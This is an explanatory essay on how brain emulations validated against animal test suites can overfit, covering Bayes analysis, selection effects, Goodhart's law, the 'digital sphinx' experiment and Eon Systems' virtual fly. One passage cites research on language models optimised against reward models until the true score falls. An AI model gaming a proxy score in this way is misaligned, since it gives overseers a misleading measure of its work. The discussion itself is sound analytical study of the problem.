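# Overfitting brain emulations to a known set of animal tests

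## What is an animal validation suite meant to show?

Whole brain emulation is the attempt to build a computer model, called an emulation, that does what a particular nervous system does by reproducing its internal workings. The distant goal is to emulate a human brain, but nearly all the working models so far cover small animals or pieces of larger ones. The usual plan is to emulate the worm, the fish, the fly and the mouse before the human.

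That plan suggests a way to decide whom to trust. Before anyone relies on an emulation of a person, its makers could be required to emulate several animals and show that the copies match the originals. A validation suite is a set of tests for this purpose, with pass marks. The builder is the human team, company or AI system that makes the emulation and chooses its parameters, which are adjustable numbers that determine such things as how strongly one neuron drives the next. The assessor sets and scores the tests, and ideally has no stake in the builder's success.

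An animal validation suite is meant to show an emulation's fidelity, which is how closely it matches the animal across all the conditions of interest, including those nobody tested. The untested conditions cause most of the difficulty, because a suite can only sample the conditions and the assessor has to judge the rest from that sample.

### Copying the behaviour and copying its cause

Two models can produce the same behaviour for different reasons. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom distinguished simulation from emulation in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) kept the distinction. A simulation matches the outputs of its target by any means, while an emulation matches them because it runs the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail.

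Their illustration is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up, because the diary contains far less information than the writer's brain. A true emulation of that brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there isn't one. On questions close to what the diary covers, the model and the emulation might be impossible to tell apart.

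Having the right kind of parts doesn't show that a model is faithful either. Zanichelli and colleagues set minimum requirements for calling a model an emulation, but they note that a model can meet them and still be inaccurate. Faithfulness therefore has to be measured separately.

### Why animals come first

Emulations are tested against animals mainly because an experimenter can repeat a test on an animal many times, record from inside its brain, and switch parts of that brain on or off. In the worm *C. elegans*, Randi and colleagues (2023) activated neurons with light while imaging the others to measure how signals travel between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the anatomy would not have predicted. An animal's behaviour may therefore be hard to predict from its connectome alone, which is the map of its neurons and the synapses that join them.

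Ethical barriers and the difficulty of delivering genes and light rule out this kind of stimulation in a living human brain. The best recordings that Zanichelli and colleagues describe from high-density probes during surgery captured about 100 neurons at a time, out of some 86 billion, and usually lasted 10 to 20 minutes.

Animals also come in large numbers, so assessors can measure how much individuals vary. Even in worms of the same age and sex, 40 to 50 percent of the synaptic connections can differ from one individual to the next. An assessor who doesn't know how much real worms differ from each other cannot say whether an emulated worm differs from them by too much. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested tolerating any deviation smaller than the brain's own "noise floor", the variation that appears when one repeats the same biological trial. Measuring that variation requires an animal on which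 one can repeat the trial.

### Where the models stand

The table gives the picture that Zanichelli and colleagues drew in September 2025.

| Nervous system | Neurons | Connectome | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, in about ten versions | Partial nervous systems in simulated bodies that crawl |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections unfinished | Single circuits, a simulated swimmer, predictors of brain activity |
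| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | Complete | Whole-brain model, tested on feeding and grooming, without a body |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, only partly corrected | Patches of cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, almost all uncorrected | Full-size trial runs with inferred wiring |

Neuron count is a poor guide to a model's quality. The human-scale entry is the clearest example. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a companion essay to the survey, a group at Fudan University in China ran 86 billion simulated neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of natural speed, for roughly five minutes of biological time. But the group had to extrapolate the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, at a resolution far too coarse to show a single cell. The simulation was a feat of computing,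 but it gives little evidence about whether the model works as that brain does.

The small models rest on much better data but still leave a lot out. BAAIWorm, a 2024 worm model that moves through a simulated environment in a realistic zigzag, includes 136 of the worm's 300 neurons. Shiu and colleagues' 2024 fly model has over 127,000 neurons and takes its connections from the real connectome. But its neurons stay silent until stimulated, unlike those in a living fly's brain, and it omits gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells.

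Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing models on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all of them. An Asimov Press article lists the components its author thinks any viable emulation would need (wiring, some non-neuronal cells and hormone-like signals, accurate activity, and connections that change with use) and finds no model that has them all. No working model of any brain, including that of the 300-neuron worm, yet counts as validated. Validating one would be difficult because the field "lacks standardized evaluation criteria", according to the survey. No animal emulation has gone through a formal qualifying suite, so any account of how builders would respond to such a suite has to rely on related evidence.

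### What the tests would look like

Researchers have proposed three kinds of test, and Zanichelli and colleagues would like to see them combined.

A validation suite can test whether a model predicts neural activity. ZAPBench, among the most advanced benchmarks in the field, uses a two-hour recording of more than 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish, taken about once a second while the fish reacted to moving patterns, flashes and other visual scenes. A model receives 10 seconds of the recording and has to predict the next 30. Each neuron's score is the average absolute difference between its predicted and recorded activity across all time steps. This score is exact and easy to compare between models, but it doesn't directly measure whether a model reproduces the brain's mechanisms. For example, one model built on this dataset is a general-purpose network that predicts the next frames of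 the brain video. It has no connectome or body and would not count as an emulation.

Another approach judges a model only by its behaviour. Zador and colleagues (2023) proposed an "embodied Turing test", which a virtual animal passes if observers cannot tell its behaviour from that of the real one. For example, an artificial beaver might build a dam, or a simulated fly might dodge in flight. To take such a test, an emulation needs a brain-body interface, the part of the model that turns body signals into neural input and neural output into movement. The test is so far more a concept than a working benchmark. The closest thing to a concrete example may be simZFish, a zebrafish model that Liu and colleagues put into a swimming robot in 2024. Real larvae keep their place in a current by swimming against it, guided by the apparent motion of their surroundings, and the robot did the same using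 only vision. However, its controller is a much simplified brain that treats whole populations of neurons as single units.

Perturbation tests address the question of causes most directly. The assessor removes, silences or activates part of the nervous system in both the model and the animal, and compares the effects. Shiu and colleagues did this with their fly model. They first set its one free parameter, the overall strength of its synapses, so that strong stimulation of sugar-sensing neurons drove a feeding motor neuron to about 80 percent of its maximum firing. Then they silenced particular neurons in the model and compared the results with flies in which they had silenced the same neurons genetically. They also activated neurons in live flies with light to see whether the predicted behaviour followed. Across these tests and comparisons with recorded activity, the model got 91 percent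 of 164 predictions right. This is a strong result for a model with one adjustable number, but it comes mainly from two well-studied circuits, for feeding and for grooming the antennae, which account for only part of a fly's behaviour.

### A standard repertoire

*Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) makes the most explicit case for turning such tests into a standard measure. It focuses on human emulations, whose builders must make many design choices, such as how finely to divide each neuron, how small a time step to use, and which molecules to leave out. Every gain in detail costs money. Linssen and Koene argue that to choose sensibly, builders need a broad battery of tests at two levels. Some would measure the network's firing rates, the intervals between spikes, and how closely its neurons fire in step. Others would test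 the emulated person with mazes, memory tasks, language tests and the like. Fidelity is then how closely the emulation's profile of scores matches the original's.

On this view, a higher score isn't necessarily better. If the original person was dyslexic, the emulation should be too. Linssen and Koene say the metrics are meant to inform a comparison and are not scores to improve. Yet they also expect builders to optimise their models for the highest fidelity a budget allows, and companies to compete on it. These positions are hard to reconcile, because once customers choose products by their agreement with a test battery, companies will treat that agreement as a score to improve, even if the battery's designers didn't intend it.

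They write that no canonical battery exists, and that it isn't clear which tests are necessary or which scores are good enough. Even a comprehensive battery would be necessary but not sufficient for judging an emulation. One could also argue that the definition of fidelity has to include untested conditions. If fidelity means only agreement on the tests, we can't express the worry that an emulation agrees on the tests and nowhere else.

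### From a passing worm to a human brain

Nobody would go to all this trouble just to certify a worm. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend learning how structure determines function in small animals, where researchers can measure nearly everything, and then applying what they learn to larger brains, where they cannot. They expect complete recordings of a human brain at the level of single neurons to stay permanently out of reach. A human emulation would therefore have to borrow much of its credibility from the animals that came before it, by an argument with three steps:

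1. This emulation passed the suite, so it is faithful to the animal beyond the tests.
2. It is faithful, so the method that built it is sound.
3. The method is sound, so people can trust it on a human brain.

A known test is one whose content the builder can see while building the emulation. Passing a suite of known tests may not show that the emulation is faithful, because the builder can adjust parameters until the output fits. Very different settings of neurons and synapses can produce similar output, so a match to some of the data does not show that the model has the right mechanisms. Zanichelli and colleagues raise this problem about the Blue Brain Project's large model of rat cortex. An emulation adjusted this way may overfit, meaning that it matches the tests used in building it better than comparable cases that were not used.

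Tuning an emulation to pass its tests also weakens the conclusion about the method used to build it. Suppose a builder's way of estimating synaptic strength from brain scans is badly off. The builder notices that the fly emulation fails a feeding test and corrects the strengths until it passes. The corrected emulation might even be a good one, but the builder needed recordings from flies to fix the estimates. No such recordings exist for a human brain, so the method would leave the error in place there.

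Generalizing from animals to people would be unreliable even if the builder had never seen the tests. Many worm neurons signal with graded voltages, while human neurons mostly fire spikes. The mouse is the first animal on the list whose brain is too large to record in full, so builders must infer function from structure, and the human brain has about a thousand times as many neurons as the mouse's. Keeping the suite secret would not remove these differences, but it would make it more likely that builders bring a sound method to the human brain rather than a set of corrections that happened to pass the animal tests.

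## Why does tuning toward a known test weaken what a pass shows?

A pass is evidence that an emulation is faithful only to the extent that unfaithful emulations tend to fail. Tuning makes unfaithful emulations fail less often, even if the test and its pass mark stay the same. We can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how much this weakens the evidence from a pass.

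Write F for "the emulation is faithful". The assessor wants to know the chance of F given a pass:

P(F | pass) = P(pass | F) × P(F) / [P(pass | F) × P(F) + P(pass | not F) × P(not F)]

The fraction divides the chance that an emulation is faithful and passes by the chance that it passes, whether or not it is faithful.

Now some invented numbers. Suppose that one emulation in five is faithful, and that faithful ones pass 95 percent of the time (they sometimes fail because animals vary and recordings are noisy). If builders have never seen the test, 10 percent of unfaithful emulations pass by luck. If builders have tuned toward it, 90 percent do. For every 100 emulations, the results look like this:

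| | Faithful emulations that pass (of 20) | Unfaithful emulations that pass (of 80) | Chance that a passing emulation is faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 19 | 8 | 19/27, about 0.70 |
| Tuned | 19 | 72 | 19/91, about 0.21 |

After tuning, a pass barely changes the assessor's probability that an emulation is faithful, which started at 0.20. The faithful emulations are as good as before, but they are now only about 1.06 times as likely to pass as unfaithful ones, down from 9.5 times without tuning.

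Tuning often makes emulations better too, since fitting a model to data is the normal way to improve it, so the example is unfair in holding the share of faithful emulations fixed at 20 percent. But even if tuning raised that share to 50 percent, the chance of fidelity after a pass would be about 0.51, so the pass would still add almost nothing. To get the chance back to 0.70, tuning would have to raise the share to about 69 percent. The assessor would need a reason other than the test result to believe that it had, because faithful and unfaithful emulations would now pass at nearly the same rate.

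In practice the assessor doesn't know the second pass rate either. That rate depends on how the builder arrived at the emulation, which the assessor can't tell from the score. So two emulations with the same score can deserve very different amounts of trust.

### Four routes to a tuned pass

The most direct way to tune toward a known test is to train on its score. Modellers used to set a neuron model's few parameters by hand, but many newer simulators are differentiable, so software can calculate how a small change in each parameter would change the output. The builder can then use gradient descent, the method behind most modern AI systems, to adjust many parameters at once to reduce the mismatch with the recordings. If those recordings are also the test, a small mismatch is what the tuning was designed to produce. Zanichelli and colleagues use recordings both to set the parameters and as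 the benchmark, though they also recommend checking models against activity held out from the tuning.

None of this requires intent to deceive. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, a guide for academic researchers, warns that if test data is public, one can't assume that people have kept it out of training. It describes the results of developing a model to the test set as heavily overoptimistic.

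The builder who corrected synaptic strengths by hand after each failure, until the fly passed its feeding test, was doing a slower version of the same thing. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, such trial and error "often fails to generalize". The builder may think of each change as a repair, and some will be. But people look for errors when a test fails and tend to stop looking when it passes, so any error that happens to help the score is likely to remain. Software engineers have the same problem with fuzzers, programs that look for bugs by feeding unusual inputs to other programs. *Fuzzing* (2022) describes a fuzzer developed against one fixed benchmark as "unintentionally optimized" for that benchmark's particular properties.

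A builder can also get a misleading pass without any tuning, by making many variants and reporting only the best. Suppose a builder makes 20 unfaithful variants of a fly emulation, each with an independent 10 percent chance of passing. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent, so the chance that at least one passes is about 88 percent. That is close to the 90 percent of the tuned case, even though nobody changed a parameter in response to a result. With only seven variants, at least one lucky pass is already more likely than not. Now suppose the builder's variants are either all faithful or all unfaithful, with the same prior as before. An assessor who hears only that at least one of the 20 passed should put the chance of fidelity at about 22 percent.

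The assumption of independence matters because twenty near-copies would pass or fail together, and the chance of a lucky pass would stay close to 10 percent. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) lists the correlation between candidates, the number of candidates and the amount of data among the factors that determine how misleading the winner's score is. *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on approving model updates, explains that a validation score is unbiased for a single model fixed in advance. The highest of many noisy scores, however, will on average exceed what the winner would achieve on new data. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) says this bias is small with only a few candidates but can be severe with a great many.

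Some builders select in this way knowingly. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots, let some companies test variants privately and publish only the best score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants from Meta in a single month before the release of Llama 4. The same selection can also happen unplanned. If 20 labs each submit one unfaithful emulation, once, and the field celebrates the one that passes, the odds of a false pass are the same as for one lab with 20 variants.

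The last route is to choose what counts as a pass after seeing the results. An emulated zebrafish larva might turn in the right direction when its surroundings move, but turn too late. It passes if the assessor scores direction and fails if they score timing. There are many such choices. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a paper on simplified models of brain activity, notes that comparisons between models depend on the type of recording, the statistic that summarises it, the features evaluated and the fitting procedure. If an unfaithful emulation had a 10 percent chance of passing under each of five independent scoring methods, it would have a 41 percent chance of passing at least one. Real scoring methods overlap, so the true figure would be lower. An assessor who sees the results first may choose direction in good faith, because there are decent arguments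 for scoring either direction or timing.

A rule against cheating would therefore leave most of the problem unsolved. Hiding the tuning makes the problem worse, particularly when a builder has tried many variants, because an assessor who knows that the builder tried 20 variants can at least allow for them.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

These are all cases of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity will tend "to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People more often quote a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In an animal suite, the test score is supposed to measure fidelity. Overfitting is a special case of the law in which the measure is a score on a limited sample and the goal includes everything outside that sample.

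*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the relationship between a measure and a goal can break down: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The paper notes that these often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. In the simplest model, the score is fidelity plus a random error, so picking the highest score also favors errors that happened to raise it. If an assessor compares several mouse emulations with a handful of real mice in a maze, the winning emulation is probably better than average, but those particular mice probably also happened to behave the way it does.

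The size of this effect is easy to calculate if fidelity and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). The winner's expected real lead over the average is then its observed lead multiplied by

Var(fidelity) / [Var(fidelity) + Var(error)]

where Var stands for variance, a measure of spread. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a proof. If fidelity and error vary equally, half of the winner's lead is real.

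This effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but fairly mild. Higher scores still go with higher fidelity on average, and an assessor who knows the size of the error can discount for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the variant that seems easiest to beat, for which one can "just use Bayes". *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The objection has some force, because the relationship between score and fidelity never collapses in this simple model.

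The effect stays mild only if very large errors are rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that very large errors are more common than very high values of the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. Selecting more strictly then makes the choice worse. This result assumes that the goal and the error are independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption and found that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both tails are thin. The errors in an animal suite's scores might have a thick tail if, for example, a bug in the scoring software occasionally gave near-perfect marks to a model that did nothing sensible.

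In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the score into a range where its old relationship to what it is meant to measure no longer holds. Among ordinary zebrafish models, a smaller error in predicting neural activity may well go with a better model of the fish's brain. But recordings such as those in ZAPBench track calcium, a slow and indirect sign of electrical activity. Once a model predicts the fish's activity as well as such a recording allows, any further gain has to come from fitting quirks of the dye and the microscope. Manheim and Garrabrant give a similar example of a wind gauge that reads too low at wind speeds above its design range.

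Gao and colleagues followed the full course of such a decline in language models. They treated the scores of one large model as the truth, trained smaller models to predict those scores, and then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models. The true score rose at first and later fell. When they generated n answers and kept the one that a smaller model rated best, the true score R followed a simple curve:

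R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far selection has moved the answers from their starting point, and α and β are constants for a given setup. The benefit peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β. They expected extremal Goodhart to be the main cause of the fall. Their artificial setting let them read the true score directly. To draw the same curve for a brain emulation, an assessor would need a direct measure of fidelity, which the suite was supposed to provide.

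Causal Goodhart occurs when somebody improves a measure without improving what it is meant to measure. For example, a builder can make an emulated worm crawl at the right speed by changing the stiffness of the simulated muscles or the friction of the simulated ground. Crawling speed looks like a reasonable sign that the emulated nervous system is right, because real worms with healthy nervous systems crawl at a normal speed, but these changes improve the score without correcting the nervous system. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher who alters pupils' grades without teaching them anything.

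Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with aims of its own. Suppose a company may sell human emulations once its emulated mouse has passed, and it knows which maze the assessor uses. It could add a module that recognises the maze and replays the route of a real mouse. The reward the assessor offers for passing gives the company its motive. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story in which British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The second party can use any of the other three mechanisms, which may be why the same critic finds "adversarial" too broad to be a very useful category.

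### Overfitting a building method

A method for building emulations can overfit, just as a single emulation can. The method is the procedure that turns scans and other data into a working model, and it might include a rule that converts the size of each synapse into its strength. Such rules are plausible, and Zanichelli and colleagues point to a 2021 experiment in which synapse size reliably predicted strength in one area of mouse cortex.

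Suppose a lab has 20 of these rules. It applies each one to the fly, makes no corrections, and keeps the rule whose emulated fly passes. The lab has then picked the rule because it suited flies, even though nobody tuned the emulation itself. That emulation may still be faithful, because the rule may be right for flies. But if the lab does the same with worms, fish and mice, it will end up with a rule that suits four animals, which is only limited evidence that the rule will suit people.

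This kind of overfitting is harder to detect. An assessor can catch an overfitted fly emulation by testing it on something new that real flies do, where it will tend to do worse than on the tests that shaped it. But new fly tests might never expose an overfitted method, because its fly could pass them all, so the assessor would need a new species, with its own connectome and recordings. The usual plan has four animals, so even a complete programme yields only four results for each method.

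Passing the tests for four animals may be little stronger evidence than passing for one. Builders can revise the method after each failure, and a flaw that does no harm in one small brain may do no harm in the next. An unsound method could therefore be much more likely to pass all four than the 1 in 10,000 chance it would have if it had an independent 10 percent chance with each animal.

The selection is also hard to see, because it can take place over years and across many labs, and people rarely publish how many methods they abandoned. An assessor can ask one builder for a record of its variants, but nobody keeps such a record for a whole field. According to *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* (2018), machine learning researchers understand how an individual model overfits but have very few safeguards against overfitting to their benchmarks as a field.

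*Fuzzing* describes how a benchmark misled people about a method. A team added a search technique based on gradient descent to an existing fuzzer, along with some related changes, and the new fuzzer did extremely well on LAVA-M, a popular benchmark. But all the bugs planted in LAVA-M depended on "magic bytes", specific values that an input must contain. One of the related changes was a known trick for extracting such values, and it accounted for most of the improvement. Similarly, a lab could credit its new way of reading brain scans for success with worms and flies when the cause was a minor setting that happens to suit small brains.

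There is also evidence against this concern. *HARENA* (2026) tested 16 neural network designs that identify what people are doing from wearable sensors. Their inventors had mostly reported results on the same few datasets. Across 29 datasets, including 14 that none of the original publications had used, the designs showed no consistent advantage on the datasets their inventors had reported, and the same group of designs continued to perform best. The comparison cannot rule out that unreported datasets also guided the designs. All 29 datasets also recorded human activity, so moving between them is a much smaller step than moving from a worm to a person.

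If methods suit some species better than others, it seems sensible to give most weight to the mouse, the animal on the list closest to us. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) tried a comparable policy for tests of whether a classifier relies on misleading cues. For each of eight datasets, it took the method that had done best on the most similar benchmark, and this was the best choice for five of them. However, builders have less complete data for the mouse than for any other animal on the list.

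For a human emulation, an overfitted method matters more than an overfitted fly emulation. Nobody will copy the fly's tuned parameters into a human emulation, so a badly fitted fly emulation need not affect the human one, provided that people don't take its pass as proof of the method. But builders would reuse the method, along with any flaw that the animal tests missed, and they would have no whole-brain human recordings to reveal that flaw.

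One way around the shortage of species is to test on artificial brains. Carboncopies, an organisation that works on whole brain emulation, proposes a challenge in which the organisers generate virtual brain tissue whose workings they know completely. Entrants receive only the kind of data that a scan or an electrode would supply, and the organisers score how well each method recovers those workings. Carboncopies suggests treating the data as if they came from a newly discovered species, perhaps with an unexpected neural code. This would test the method directly, and on far more cases than four animals can provide. But people have to design the artificial brains, and a method that wins repeatedly may only be tuned to those designers' habits.

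## Can a model with the wrong brain pass for the right animal?

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington connected a simulated worm brain to a simulated fly body and got it to walk like a fly. They built it as a warning to other modellers. They knew from the start that the brain was wrong, so the walk, however realistic, could not be evidence that the model was faithful to the animal.

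### How a worm came to walk like a fly

The sphinx's brain simulates all 302 neurons of the *C. elegans* nervous system. The strength of each connection depends on the number of synapses in the connectome, and the chemical that the sending neuron releases determines whether the connection excites or inhibits. The body is an existing physics model of a fruit fly, with 42 actuators that move its six legs and 148 sensors that measure the angles of the legs and body and how fast those angles are changing.

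Worms have no legs, so the team had to invent an interface between the worm's brain and the fly's body. They mixed the sensor signals in random proportions and fed the mixtures to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. This "random projection" did not depend on what those neurons do in a worm, so a neuron that normally detects a chemical might receive a blend of leg angles. An artificial neural network called a decoder then turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs.

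The team trained only the decoder, leaving the worm's connections and the random inputs unchanged. They trained it to imitate the recorded leg movements of real walking flies, using deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network by trial and error to earn a higher score. After training, the joint angles and leg coordination closely resembled a real fly's, judging by a video and by sample traces laid over the recordings.

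The gait was realistic because it came from real flies. Once the legs are stepping, the sensors send a repeating signal and the worm's neurons respond with a repeating pattern. The decoder can then learn which forces go with which part of the pattern. Brunton and colleagues compare this to reservoir computing, a technique in which engineers leave a network of artificial neurons untrained and train only the part that reads its activity. The network's responses have to be varied enough, but its exact wiring hardly matters. They say a randomly connected network could have done as well as the worm's brain.

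They also argue that an unrealistic interface makes a model meaningless even if its brain and body are each accurate. An assessor would find this harder to detect than a worm's connectome in a fly, which anyone who checks the wiring will notice. A builder could join a correct fly connectome to a correct fly body with a trained decoder, and the model could pass both a wiring check and a gait test even though the decoder produced nearly all of the gait.

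### What the reviewers missed

The journal eLife published the paper in August 2026 with three public reviews. Its editors called the evidence for the basic claim solid. The reviewers mostly agreed with the warning but found the experiment limited.

The claim that a random network would have done equally well is untested. One reviewer of *The digital sphinx* asked the team to replace the connectome with a random network, a shuffled version of itself, or some other simple dynamical system, but the paper reports none of these controls. If the model had walked just as well with shuffled connections, we would know that the worm's specific wiring didn't matter. If it had walked badly, the wiring must have contributed something, and "meaningless" would be too strong a word. The main warning holds either way, because the model used a worm's wiring instead of a fly's.

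Walking may also be an easy behaviour to reproduce. Researchers think that fairly simple rhythm-generating circuits drive a fly's walk, and a worm's nervous system also produces rhythms to make the worm undulate. The decoder may therefore have found a real worm rhythm and used it to drive the legs. The reviewer who raised this point suspected that the worm connectome would be harder to adapt to other behaviours, such as navigating by sight. Another reviewer added that imitating a short stretch of behaviour may be computationally simple, in which case success would mean little even for a model built entirely from biological data. The sphinx therefore shows that a model with the wrong brain can pass a test of steady walking, but not how many other tests such a model could pass.

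The third reviewer raised the hardest question for an assessor. If the team had put a fly's brain in the middle, connected the senses properly, and not known that anything was wrong, could they have discovered from the trained model whether it was meaningful? The paper doesn't describe a way to tell. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, where they used deep reinforcement learning to train a controller laid out as the fly's connectome to walk in a simulated body. One of the sphinx's reviewers raised the possibility that a meaningful solution would use few neurons, since the sphinx's used many.

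### The fly that Eon Systems "uploaded"

The sphinx was aimed at a video of a virtual fly from Eon Systems, a San Francisco company. In the video, the fly walks toward food, stops to clean off imaginary dust, walks on and eats. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Brunton's team had started the project in December 2025 and hurried to finish the preprint after Eon released the video. Eon had earlier approached Brunton and her colleague John Tuthill about working together, but no collaboration followed.

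Eon's chief executive announced the result on 8 March 2026. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". He attributed this to the graph of connections, their weights, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a simple model of how a neuron fires. He admitted that the fly could not form long-term memories and that nobody had scanned the body the brain came from. His cofounder Alex Wissner-Gross went further, saying in remarks quoted by Cointelegraph that the fly was a copy of a biological brain making a body move, "not a reinforcement learning policy mimicking biology".

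Two days after Andregg's announcement, the company explained how the fly worked. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) lists many more than four ingredients:

| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Connections between neurons, and their relative strengths | The connectome |
| Whether a neuron excites or inhibits | Software predictions of the chemical it releases |
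| Visual system | A separate model, based on the connectome and trained on a visual task |
| How strongly a taste or touch excites the sensory neurons | Set by hand |
| Which neurons control turning, speed, grooming and feeding | A few that earlier experiments had linked to each behaviour |
| How much those neurons change the body's movement | Set by hand |
| Leg movements | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
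| Shape of the body | An X-ray scan of another fly |

The connectome therefore influences only the speed and direction of the fly's walk, which the controllers can already produce. It acts through a handful of descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 of them. Eon compares these neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let one predict a lot about the car without simulating its engine. The comparison is reasonable for someone who wants to predict where the fly will go, but in making it, Eon also concedes that the model leaves out the mechanisms that turn a command into a step.

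Vision contributes even less. Eon describes the activity of the visual neurons as somewhat "decorative" because it has no substantial influence on what the fly does. According to Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the glowing brain on the right of the video shows this visual activity. If so, the brain activity that viewers saw had little effect on the fly's behaviour.

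The technical post is much more careful than the announcement. It calls the fly "a research platform and a demonstration platform" and warns against taking it as proof that structure alone can recover all of a fly's behaviour. Philip Shiu, who heads engineering at Eon, told The Transmitter that it isn't "a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Eon also says it is drafting a framework for specifying how faithful an emulation is.

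### Would another brain have done as well?

Carboncopies argues that the body model can hide errors in the brain model. A body that can already balance and walk will turn a noisy or badly timed signal into a proper step. Output from a random generator, or from another animal's brain, could then produce fly-like behaviour. The virtual world may also hide errors, because it presents one cue at a time and each cue may have only one sensible response. Carboncopies calls the leg movements "hard-coded", while Eon says it slightly modified existing controllers trained to imitate walking flies. This difference hardly affects the argument, since neither kind of movement comes from the connectome.

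Srinivas Turaga, a group leader at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, made a similar point when he told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the same body in this way might produce a walking fly. He said it was unclear whether Eon's model was more accurate than a random network, because Eon hadn't published the specifics. By the autumn of 2026 there was still no peer-reviewed paper on the combined fly, according to *Муха на экране*, an overview in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант.

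The critics are probably right about the walking and less clearly right about the rest. A random network might keep the legs moving, but it is unlikely to start grooming when dust touches the antennae and start feeding when sugar touches the mouth. Those responses require signals to get from the right sensory neurons to the right output neurons, and the connectome supplies the routes, so they are evidence for the brain model. But Eon reports in its post that the brain model had already simulated both grooming and feeding without a body, so adding the body provided little new evidence about the brain, though it made the demonstration look much more complete.

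### What the 91 percent measures

The 91 percent comes from *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024), which reported it as that earlier, bodiless model's score on 164 predictions about feeding and grooming circuits. None of the predictions is about walking, finding food or anything else that requires a body, so Andregg's "behavior accuracy" is a poor description of the number.

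Even as a score for the brain model, it needs some unpacking. A large share of the predictions come from one experiment, in which the team used light to activate 106 types of neuron in live flies, one type at a time, and watched whether the fly extended its proboscis (its feeding tube). The results looked like this:

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
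| Model predicted none | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. This may be why Eon's first announcement, which appears in Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload*, credits the brain model with predicting motor behaviour at 95 percent accuracy. Троицкий вариант points out that the 2024 paper doesn't claim this.

But most types of neuron don't make a fly extend its proboscis, so a "model" that always predicted no extension would have been right about 92 of the 106 types, or 87 percent. The top row of the table is better evidence. Only 14 of the 106 types caused extension, and the model predicted it for 11 types and was right about 10 of them. Shiu and colleagues report that the model's accuracy on predictions outside this experiment was 84 percent.

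That is still an impressive result, because the team had little room to tune the model. Its one fitted number is the effect of a single synapse, which they set by how strongly a feeding neuron called MN9 responded to sugar. When they made this number 30 percent smaller or larger and adjusted the sensory input to compensate, accuracy fell from 91 percent to 85 and 88 percent. If the original accuracy had depended on careful tuning, we would expect a much larger drop.

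Shiu and colleagues also ran one of the controls that the sphinx lacks. They randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections and stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons again. MN9 responded strongly in every run with the real connectome, but in only 1 of 100 shuffled runs. The team had set the free parameter to make MN9 respond to this stimulus, so the real connectome's success means little. But the 99 failures show that the same parameter value doesn't work with just any wiring. A tougher control would have refitted the parameter for each shuffled brain before testing it.

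Some of the confirmed predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that one group of taste neurons, Ir94e, helps attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. When the team activated them in live flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often to weak sugar but still responded to strong sugar. Bitter-sensing neurons suppressed the response to both, as the model had also predicted.

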